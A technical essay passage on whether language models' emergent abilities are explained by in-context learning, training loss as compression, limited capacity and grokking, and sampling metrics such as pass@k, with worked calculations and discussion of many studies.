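GPT-3's addition scores suggest that both effects occur. In OpenAI's original tests, the largest model, which had no instruction tuning, got about 77% of two-digit sums and 34% of three-digit sums right without any solved examples. With fifty examples, it got 100% and 80% right. The examples improved its accuracy, but it did not get the method from the prompt, since it could already solve a third of the three-digit sums without them.

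The models are also old, all predating the paper's publication in August 2024. Language models now often solve mathematics problems, programming tasks and exam questions without any solved examples in the prompt. That doesn't refute Lu and colleagues, because these models have had extensive post-training. According to *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), which defends their view, instruction tuning may trigger in-context learning without examples. But if success without examples also counts as in-context learning, made implicit by post-training, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. Supporters would need independent evidence that the same internal mechanism is at work with and without examples.

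*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with base models across tasks to look for a connection between them. It interprets the benefit of scale as a better ability to use what the model learned in pre-training, not as the emergence of anything new. A correlation between the two kinds of model fits that interpretation, but it would also be likely if both simply drew on the same skills from pre-training, whatever those skills are.

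Reducing emergent abilities to in-context learning explains abilities that seem to come from nowhere, because a model that can learn a task from its prompt needs no training on that specific task. It also replaces many puzzles with one that researchers can investigate by changing the data. However, Berti and colleagues say the media already use "emergent" to mean in-context learning, and for people who use the word that way, the reduction is close to a definition.

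In-context learning does less to explain why an ability appears at a certain size. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* describes Lu and colleagues' theory as holding that in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, until it reaches a critical point and can solve a given task. This moves the threshold from the task to in-context learning but doesn't explain why there is a threshold. With the same fifty solved sums in the prompt, GPT-3's largest model was far better at three-digit addition than the 13-billion-parameter one, so the difference must come from what the two models could do with the examples.

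The work on training data suggests a better test than removing examples from the prompt. Researchers could train two models on the same sums and sentences, but shuffle one model's text so that names and patterns no longer recur within a passage. If the model trained on shuffled text failed to learn from examples in context but could still complete "556 + 497 =", its addition would not depend on in-context learning.

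## Prediction as compression, and what training loss says about abilities

A language model's loss is exactly the length of the code needed to store a text using the model. But loss alone doesn't show everything a model can do. The sharp rise in GPT-3's addition scores was not visible in its smoothly falling loss.

### Loss as code length

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. In arithmetic coding, the sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the possible next tokens, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. The sender keeps the piece belonging to the actual next token, divides that piece in the same way for the token after it, and continues to the end of the text. The message is a binary number inside the last piece. The receiver uses the model to make the same divisions and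 recovers each token by checking which piece contains the number.

Here is the calculation for three tokens:

| Probability of the token | Width of the interval afterwards | Bits spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 1/64 | 3 |

Six binary digits can distinguish 64 intervals, so the three tokens cost 6 bits in all. A model that rated 65,536 tokens equally likely would need 16 bits for each, or 48. In general, a token of probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, and rounding adds at most two bits to the whole message. For a text of $N$ tokens with loss $L$,

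$$\text{code length in bits} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = \frac{N L}{\ln 2}$$

The loss uses natural logarithms, so dividing by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, converts it to bits. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as shortening the code.

The receiver also needs a copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so sending it along with one compressed book would take far more data than sending the book uncompressed. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model's size becomes negligible if it compresses enough text. The paper also cites experiments by Delétang and colleagues, first released in 2023, which found that language models work in practice as general-purpose compressors.

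### The argument from compression to abilities

Suppose a text contains sums of two random numbers below 1,000. Encoding each answer takes about 10.7 bits with a model based only on how often each answer occurs, but almost none with a model that can add. Similarly, the record of a chess game takes fewer bits with a model that excludes illegal moves. People write about many subjects, so the shortest code for their writing should come from a model of whatever produced it, including the rules of arithmetic and chess.

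Loss and code length are provably equivalent, but the inference from short codes to abilities relies on an argument about the best possible compressor, which doesn't establish which regularities a real network will find, or in what order. Gradient descent can take a very long time to find a simple rule such as sparse parity. Two networks with the same code length can also have different abilities, for instance if one remembers more names and the other is better at sums.

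Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a strong version of this view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. To test how far this holds for real models, researchers have to measure the models' compression and abilities separately.

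### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues did this for 31 public models and 12 benchmarks. They used about 100 million characters each of web pages, code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers counted bits per character. They also gave every model the same amount of context, since a longer context makes text easier to predict.

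Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the line by about 3 points. Compression of mathematics papers predicted mathematics scores better than compression of web pages did. The Qwen models scored above the line on mathematics, but they had apparently seen some of the test problems in training, so the researchers left them out of that fit.

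More computation and better data could improve both compression and the abilities, so a correlation like this doesn't show that compression causes the abilities. It is also little evidence for or against sudden gains, because averaging several benchmarks smooths out jumps, and Huang and colleagues deliberately chose well-trained models, in which the abilities had probably already appeared. Their sample can't support their claim that the linear relation is a universal principle.

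The link between compression and benchmark scores did not hold up well for newer programming models. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same Python benchmarks in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear correlation. Formatting was part of the problem. On one benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 gave 136 responses from which the researchers could extract no code. After a short round of training on examples in the right format, it gave one such response.

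They gave all the models this extra training and tested them on a wider range of programming tasks. The logarithm of the score now correlated strongly with bits per character, at −0.956. They chose the logarithm after comparing it with the plain score, so the close fit partly results from that choice. A logarithmic relationship still makes sense, because when every token of an answer has to be right, the logarithm of accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as the loss rises.

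### Abilities that start at a certain loss

Plots of benchmark scores against model size don't show how long each model trained. Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and a model with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens. All three trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

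At the same loss, models of different sizes had almost the same scores. On eight benchmarks, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were the MMLU exam, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. On these, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve.

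Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All of them stayed near chance on the four hard benchmarks. A model with 6 billion parameters could therefore beat chance after 3 trillion tokens of training but not after 500 billion. This is consistent with the idea that some small models lack an ability only because their training stopped too early.

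On this evidence, Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. The 2022 definition then follows as a special case. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no model can get below, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If an ability starts at loss $\eta$, it starts at the size

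$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This explains why there is a threshold in size if there is one in loss, but not why there is one in loss.

### The Brier score and the shape of the curve

To check whether the scoring rule created the threshold, Du and colleagues regraded MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability of the correct option, which also began to rise only at the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors over all the options and is better when lower:

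$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4}(y_{ij}-\hat y_{ij})^2$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat y_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

The Brier score fell before the loss reached the threshold, but this doesn't necessarily show gradual progress, because a model can lower its score without learning anything about the subject. Suppose it picks one of four options at random and gives it 70%, with 10% for each of the others. Its expected score is 1.02. If it gives every option 25% instead, the score drops to 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. In these experiments, the score stayed at or above 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

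This also makes the earlier result on LaMDA less convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but that score could fall smoothly partly because a model becomes less overconfident.

Du and colleagues report that the score climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2, although Berti and colleagues describe the improvement as abrupt. The original paper's formal definition requires only that the score equal chance when the loss is above the threshold and improve steadily as the loss falls below it.

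The evidence is also weaker for the two mathematics benchmarks, because the researchers tried the continuous measures only on the exams. GSM8K answers count only if they are exactly right, so models with loss above the threshold might have had tiny success rates that the test was too small to detect.

Another possibility is that the models had to learn the multiple-choice format before they could improve on the exams. But RACE, the reading test, uses a similar format with solved examples, and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the exams are harder. RACE gives the model a passage that contains the answer, while the exams require outside knowledge.

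### Why 2.2 is not a universal number

The threshold depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on a passage of 400 characters. If the first model's tokeniser divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 2.0. If the second's divides it into 80 longer tokens, its loss per token is 2.5. Both models compress the passage to 0.72 bits per character, but only the first is below the threshold of 2.2.

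Loss also depends on the mixture of text. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4 on prose and 1.0 on code, which is more predictable. Its average loss is 2.26 if code makes up 10% of the text and 2.12 if code makes up 20%. The average crosses the threshold even though the model predicts neither kind of text any better. Du and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest comparing models on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

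### Models with equal loss and different abilities

Even on the same text with the same tokeniser, equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, took Llama 2, which had seen very little Basque, and continued its training on Basque text. One version trained only on Basque, and in the other, English made up 20% of the tokens. They then tested the models on Basque exams, and on puzzles in which the model had to work out a rule from examples, such as choosing the largest of three numbers. Perplexity in this table is $e$ raised to the power of the loss:

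| Parameters and training text | Perplexity on Basque | Basque exams | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, with English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| 13 billion, with English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| 13 billion, Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |

Among the 13-billion-parameter models, the version without English predicted Basque slightly better but scored 7 points lower on the Basque exams.

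The researchers traced the difference to in-context learning. The smaller model trained only on Basque dropped to almost zero accuracy on the puzzles within the first few steps and recovered only partly. Its parameters also changed more in 10 steps than those of the version trained with English changed in the whole run. Including English for only the first 10% of the steps worked about as well in Basque as including it throughout, so most of the damage must happen early.

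This narrows Du and colleagues' result more than it contradicts it, because they compared models trained on the same mixture of text, whereas the two mixtures here differed. But it rules out the simpler idea that a model's loss on a language determines what it can do in that language.

Average loss may barely change when a model learns a new ability. By a rough calculation, learning three-digit addition saves up to 10.7 bits per answer, or about 7.4 nats, the unit of the loss. If one such sum occurs in every 100,000 tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.00007. A tiny improvement in predicting common words would have the same effect. Number puzzles are probably also rare in Basque text, so a model can get much worse at them without much effect on its loss.

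Loss is also an imperfect guide to how well a model will learn later. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models with the usual setting of 0.1 and with two stronger ones. The losses were 2.6088 at 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both models with stronger weight decay did noticeably better than the one with the lowest loss.

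Models with lower loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues tested at most ten models in each group, none above 4 billion parameters, so they can't say how large the exceptions would be in bigger models. They think the advantage of low loss may dominate in very large models trained for a long time.

### OpenAI's loss record

Large developers rarely publish their losses, but in November 2026 OpenAI released figures for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured all of them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The post reports log-perplexity, which, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, is the same as the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the approximate values. They are easier to interpret when converted to bits and to the typical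 (geometric mean) probability of the right token:

| Model | Loss | Bits per token | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is almost exactly one bit per token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They did the analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

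The cause of the acceleration is unclear. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That would produce a sharp acceleration without any lasting change in the pace of discovery.

The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not be corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also notes that OpenAI had little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

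### What the loss of a base model leaves out

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example. GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

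Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But loss is measured on the base model, so later reinforcement learning doesn't change it.

Open models allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The loss of each base model and the release date of the finished one together explained 90% of the variation in scores on an index of capabilities. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web text,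 which makes OpenAI's choice of code less worrying. He does not know whether it holds for the leading closed models.

OpenAI's loss shows the opposite mismatch, with a sharp bend that does not appear in two broad measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers.

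Loss is most useful for comparing base models that share a tokeniser, a mixture of text and a training method. Even then, nobody could tell from an accurate forecast of the loss which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as observing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 only after training their models.

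Measuring the loss on a particular task's answers may work better. When Elhady and colleagues did this for the Basque exams, the version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained without English got much worse on this measure within the first few steps, while the gap in exam accuracy became prominent only at around step 3,000.

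## Limited capacity and the move from memorising to generalising

A model with a low loss compresses text by giving it a short code. It also compresses in a second sense, because it has to fit everything it learns into a fixed number of parameters. A model without room for every detail of its training text must leave some out, and a general rule can take up much less room than the cases it covers.

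Addition shows how large the difference can be. The simplest way to store all sums of two-digit numbers is a table with an entry for each of the 90 × 90 pairs. The answers run from 20 to 198, so each entry needs about 7.5 bits. The school method needs a much smaller table because it handles one column at a time. A column has 10 × 10 possible digit pairs, with or without a carry, which makes 200 cases at about 4.3 bits each.

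| Numbers added | Entries in the full table | Size of the full table | Size of the column table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 8,100 | 61,000 bits | 860 bits |
| Three digits | 810,000 | 8.8 million bits | 860 bits |
| Four digits | 81 million | 1.1 billion bits | 860 bits |

The school method also needs instructions for moving between columns, but these don't get longer as the numbers do. Memorising takes less space only if there are few sums to store. Not counting the instructions, the school method takes less space once there are more than about 115 two-digit sums.

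### How much a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured model capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on random tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it only from memory. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. If a trained model could encode a sequence in 104 bits, it had memorised the other 600.

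As the researchers added sequences, the total amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models that store each parameter in 16 bits. The average across the model shapes they tested was 3.51 bits, which rose only to 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters. The figure also depends on the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that memorised random answers to short equations.

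Morris and colleagues then switched to real text, where a model can also save bits by learning general patterns. To separate this from memorisation, they compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs 150, the smaller one has memorised 50 bits about that passage. With small training sets, the models mostly memorised. Their loss on new text rose as the training set approached their capacity, and fell quickly once the set exceeded it.

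Morris and colleagues suggest, as "one theory", that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this leads to general patterns. A larger training set also contains more to learn from, but the amount of text alone can't explain the turning point, because it depended on the model's capacity. They call this change grokking, although the word usually refers to a delay within one training run, and they compared models trained on different amounts of text.

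GPT-3's addition scores are hard to explain by limited capacity. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds for much larger models, the 13-billion-parameter version could store about 47 billion bits. Its 300 billion training tokens contained several times as much information, even at one bit per token. It was therefore well past the point at which the small models began to generalise, but it still got most three-digit sums wrong. The smaller versions of GPT-3 also had room to store the answers, if nothing else competed for the space, because a full table of three-digit sums would take up about 2% of the smallest version's capacity.

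### Why rare knowledge has a threshold

Gu, Lyu and colleagues studied that competition in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They invented 320,000 people, gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies with web text. The facts were random, so no general rule could replace memorising them. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then quickly rose above 60%. The rise came at a smaller model size when biographies made up more of the text.

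They found a similar threshold when they kept the size at 70 million parameters and changed the share of biographies. These are averages over three random seeds:

| Share of biographies in the text | Accuracy on the biographies |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The transitions also appeared in the loss, so exact-match scoring did not create them. More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still scored near zero. A small model may therefore lack an ability for reasons other than too little training.

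Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing what each bit of capacity is worth. Let $r$ be the share of biographies in the text, and $p$ the frequency of each fact within them. Using one more bit of capacity to store a fact lowers the average loss by $rp$, measured in bits. Using that bit on web text has diminishing returns, because a well-trained model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text is $C + A M^{-\alpha}$ for a capacity of $M$ bits, one more bit lowers the average loss by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$. The best use of a small model's capacity is therefore to store web patterns and no biographies at all, until the two gains are equal at

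$$M_{\text{thres}} = \left(\frac{(1-r)\,A\alpha}{r\,p}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

Above this capacity, every additional bit should go to the biographies until the model has stored them all. The change is abrupt because all the facts occur equally often, so they all become worth storing at the same capacity. If the threshold is 100 million bits and the biographies take up 15 million, a model with a capacity of 100 million bits should store none of them, and one with 115 million should store them all.

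The formula also predicts how common a fact must be before a model learns it. This minimum frequency should fall in proportion to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$. The researchers tested this with biographies that occurred at different rates. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152. Doubling a model's size therefore lets it learn facts that are a little less than half as common.

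If the theory is right, removing some biographies should help a model learn more, because each remaining one then occurs more often. Gu and colleagues found that models with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy reached 39.8% when they kept only 56.25% of the people, but was near zero when they kept 62.5%. This is strong evidence for the theory, since few other theories would predict that a model learns more facts from a smaller set.

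Real text is less uniform, and Gu and colleagues expect its thresholds to be less visible because different facts have thresholds at different model sizes. But they found a similar threshold for one simple skill, calculating the slope between two points. The coordinates ran from 0 to 99, which allows about 99 million questions, so the models could hardly have memorised most of the answers.

Limited capacity seems a weaker explanation for a skill like addition, though. A method of adding takes few bits and helps with every sum, so it should be worth storing even in a fairly small model. But the theory assumes that training always finds the best use of the capacity, and a short rule can be hard for gradient descent to find.

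### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and generalises only much later in the same training run. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in *Grokking* (2022), using problems such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible division problems and tested it on the rest, representing each number as a symbol unrelated to the others. The transformer solved nearly all the training problems within 1,000 steps, but it made little progress on the test problems for 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to solve nearly all of them.

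Limited capacity cannot have forced this network to generalise. The training answers contain about 31,000 bits, and the network's roughly 400,000 parameters could have stored about 310,000 bits even at Song and Ye's low rate. If compression explains grokking, something other than limited capacity must favour the simpler solution.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the move from memorising to generalising is driven by weight decay, which penalises large parameters. A network can lower its loss by giving right answers more confidently, but this usually takes larger parameters. If the network has one circuit that memorises answers and another that calculates them, the memorising circuit needs larger parameters for every example added to the training set, while the calculating circuit does not. With enough examples, the calculating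 circuit can produce the same confidence with smaller parameters. Training builds the memorising circuit first because it is faster to learn, and weight decay then gradually shifts the network to the calculating circuit.

This implies a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted, and then observed, that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising if they continued its training on a much smaller set. They also predicted that near the critical amount, a network could end up with a mixture of the two circuits, and they found a network whose accuracy improved late but reached only 83%.

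However, smaller parameters don't necessarily have a shorter description. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured description length more directly. They removed as much detail from the parameters as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. The compressed size rose while networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, such as weight decay, the compressed size stayed high and the networks never generalised. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, reached a similar conclusion with another measure of complexity.

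But weight decay can't be necessary, because Power and colleagues did not use it in the run that took almost a million steps. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues also produced grokking without weight decay, in networks whose parameters grew during training. They propose that a network first fits the training examples with the features it starts with, such as random combinations of the inputs, and only later learns features that suit the task.

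To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets tiny changes in the parameters fit the data, so the features hardly need to change. Increasing the constant lengthened the delay before generalisation, and reducing it could remove grokking. This result also gives another interpretation of Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's *Omnigrok* (2022), which links grokking to the size of the parameters, because large starting parameters have much the same effect as a large output constant.

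*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports further cases of grokking without weight decay, again with growing parameters. Reviewing earlier work, *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that the transition tends to be later and less sharp without weight decay. So weight decay probably helps networks generalise in many cases, but it isn't the only cause. These cases don't rule out compression in DeMoss and colleagues' sense, since a network with larger parameters can still have a shorter description.

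The order of events is harder to reconcile with compression as the cause of generalisation. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), networks learned modular addition and multiplication typically 17,000 to 18,000 steps before their internal representations became simpler, a lag about as long as they had taken to generalise. That kind of simplification came too late to cause the generalisation. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) found that its measures of complexity fell at the same time as networks generalised. The studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

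Song and Ye treat grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long networks took to memorise random answers and found that the time depended on the share of the network's capacity that the data filled:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\,e^{11.11 f}$$

Here $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the number of passes through the data, and $f$ is the size of the data divided by the capacity. Data that fill half the capacity take about 3,100 passes to memorise, and data that fill a tenth take about 37. Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had the capacity to memorise everything, because generalising was faster. Larger networks memorised sooner and then showed grokking. The network size at which memorising became faster than generalising correlated with the size at which grokking began, though it was consistently somewhat off.

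From these measurements, Song and Ye predicted that no network would grok consistently on division modulo primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, no network size they tried grokked in all ten runs. Their result explains the delay, but not how the network finds the general solution. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that grokking still has no unified explanation, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that similar learning curves can have different causes.

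### Does grokking occur in language models?

Language models usually see most of their training text about once, which leaves little opportunity for the kind of memorising that precedes grokking. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless looked for delayed generalisation in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed stable. They matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions and found that accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the passages had levelled off.

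This is weak evidence of grokking. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on a passage can become low before the model has trained on it, which means the model has generalised to the passage rather than memorised it. The jumps also result partly from how they grouped the questions. They sorted them by the checkpoint from which the model always answered correctly, so accuracy within a group had to rise by that point. They did not find one delayed jump for the data as a whole.

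After the loss levelled off, similar passages began to pass through more similar sequences of experts. The difference between these sequences correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, depending on the subject. But each correlation used at most ten checkpoints, and the researchers left out those from before accuracy began to rise. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same period of training will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

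### What a representation keeps and discards

A model can also compress its input by discarding details that don't help it predict what comes next. For example, it could give "color" and "colour" nearly the same internal vector, because the spelling makes little difference to the next word. The information bottleneck theory, which Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied to deep learning in 2015, treats training as a search for such representations. If $X$ is the input, $Z$ its representation and $Y$ the output, the best representation minimises

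$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that two things share, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. The theory predicts that a network first gains information about the output and later discards irrelevant information about the input.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, tested this on language models. They compared each internal vector with a set of random directions and recorded which ones it was closest to. From these records, they calculated how widely the vectors were spread overall, written $H(Z)$, and how widely for each particular token. The difference estimates what the vectors reveal about the input:

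$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\,H(Z\mid X=x)$$

They call this complexity. Expressivity is the same calculation with the next token in place of the input. A model counts as better compressed when it has more expressivity per unit of complexity, up to a ratio of 1. They concede that this limit is a simplification and that even a perfect representation may not reach it.

As the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. When the loss began to level off, complexity fell while expressivity held steady, as the theory predicts. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path. In the 1-billion-parameter version, both also rose at first, but the model then oscillated and slowly moved away from the limit. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum size to compress data of a given complexity.

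They also compared 47 public models on six benchmarks. The ratio of expressivity to complexity correlated with the average score at 0.52. The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with preference information, which is how much a model's vectors reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. Preference information measures what the representation contains more than how compressed it is. Post-training can increase it while hardly changing complexity, and usually also raises benchmark scores, so the 0.76 correlation could simply reflect how much post-training a model has had.

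An older objection applies to the training path too. Andrew Saxe, Yamini Bansal and colleagues found that the compression phase can be produced by the choice of activation function, which each unit applies to its input. For example, tanh flattens out near 1, so it turns 3 into 0.995 and 6 into 0.99999. As the inputs to such units grow during training, different inputs end up with almost the same output. A measure of information can register this as compression even if the network has learned nothing about which details matter. Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks don't necessarily need to compress to generalise.

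Conklin and colleagues cite both objections but can't settle them with their data, because they observed compression without changing it. A better test would be to train several language models that differ only in a penalty on complexity and compare their abilities at the same loss. DeMoss and colleagues came closest to this with small networks, of which only the regularised ones generalised. But regularisation changes more than complexity, and Kumar and colleagues trained networks that generalised without it.

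## What sampling reveals about abilities that a single answer hides

Most benchmarks use one answer per question, but a language model gives a probability to every possible answer. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the whole answer and $T$ is its length in tokens.

Suppose a model has only three possible answers, each two tokens long. It gives "ab" a probability of 0.45, "ba" 0.275 and "bb" 0.275. Greedy decoding begins with "b", because the two answers that start with "b" have a combined probability of 0.55, so it never outputs "ab", even though "ab" is the most probable answer. If "ab" is correct, the model always fails with greedy decoding but answers correctly in 45% of samples.

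### The chance that at least one answer is right

If each sampled answer is right with probability $p$, then $k$ independent samples are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 2% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one right answer in 10 samples, and an 87% chance in 100.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its questions. Two models with the same accuracy can have very different pass@k scores. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that are both right half the time. One has a 50% chance on every question, while the other always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. With ten samples per question, the first model solves 99.9% of the questions at least once and the second still solves 50%.

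Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw $n$ samples and count how many are right. If $c$ are right, the standard estimate, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses, is the chance that $k$ of those samples, picked at random, would include a right one:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 samples are right, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, it solved every problem at least once. But picking one of the 30 values at random would give a pass@100 of 97%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves such tests out of its pass@k comparison.

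Guesses also inflate ordinary accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) assumes that a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right, so its accuracy is $K+(1-K)c$. A model that scores 40% on four-option questions would know only 20% of the answers, and half of its correct answers would be guesses.

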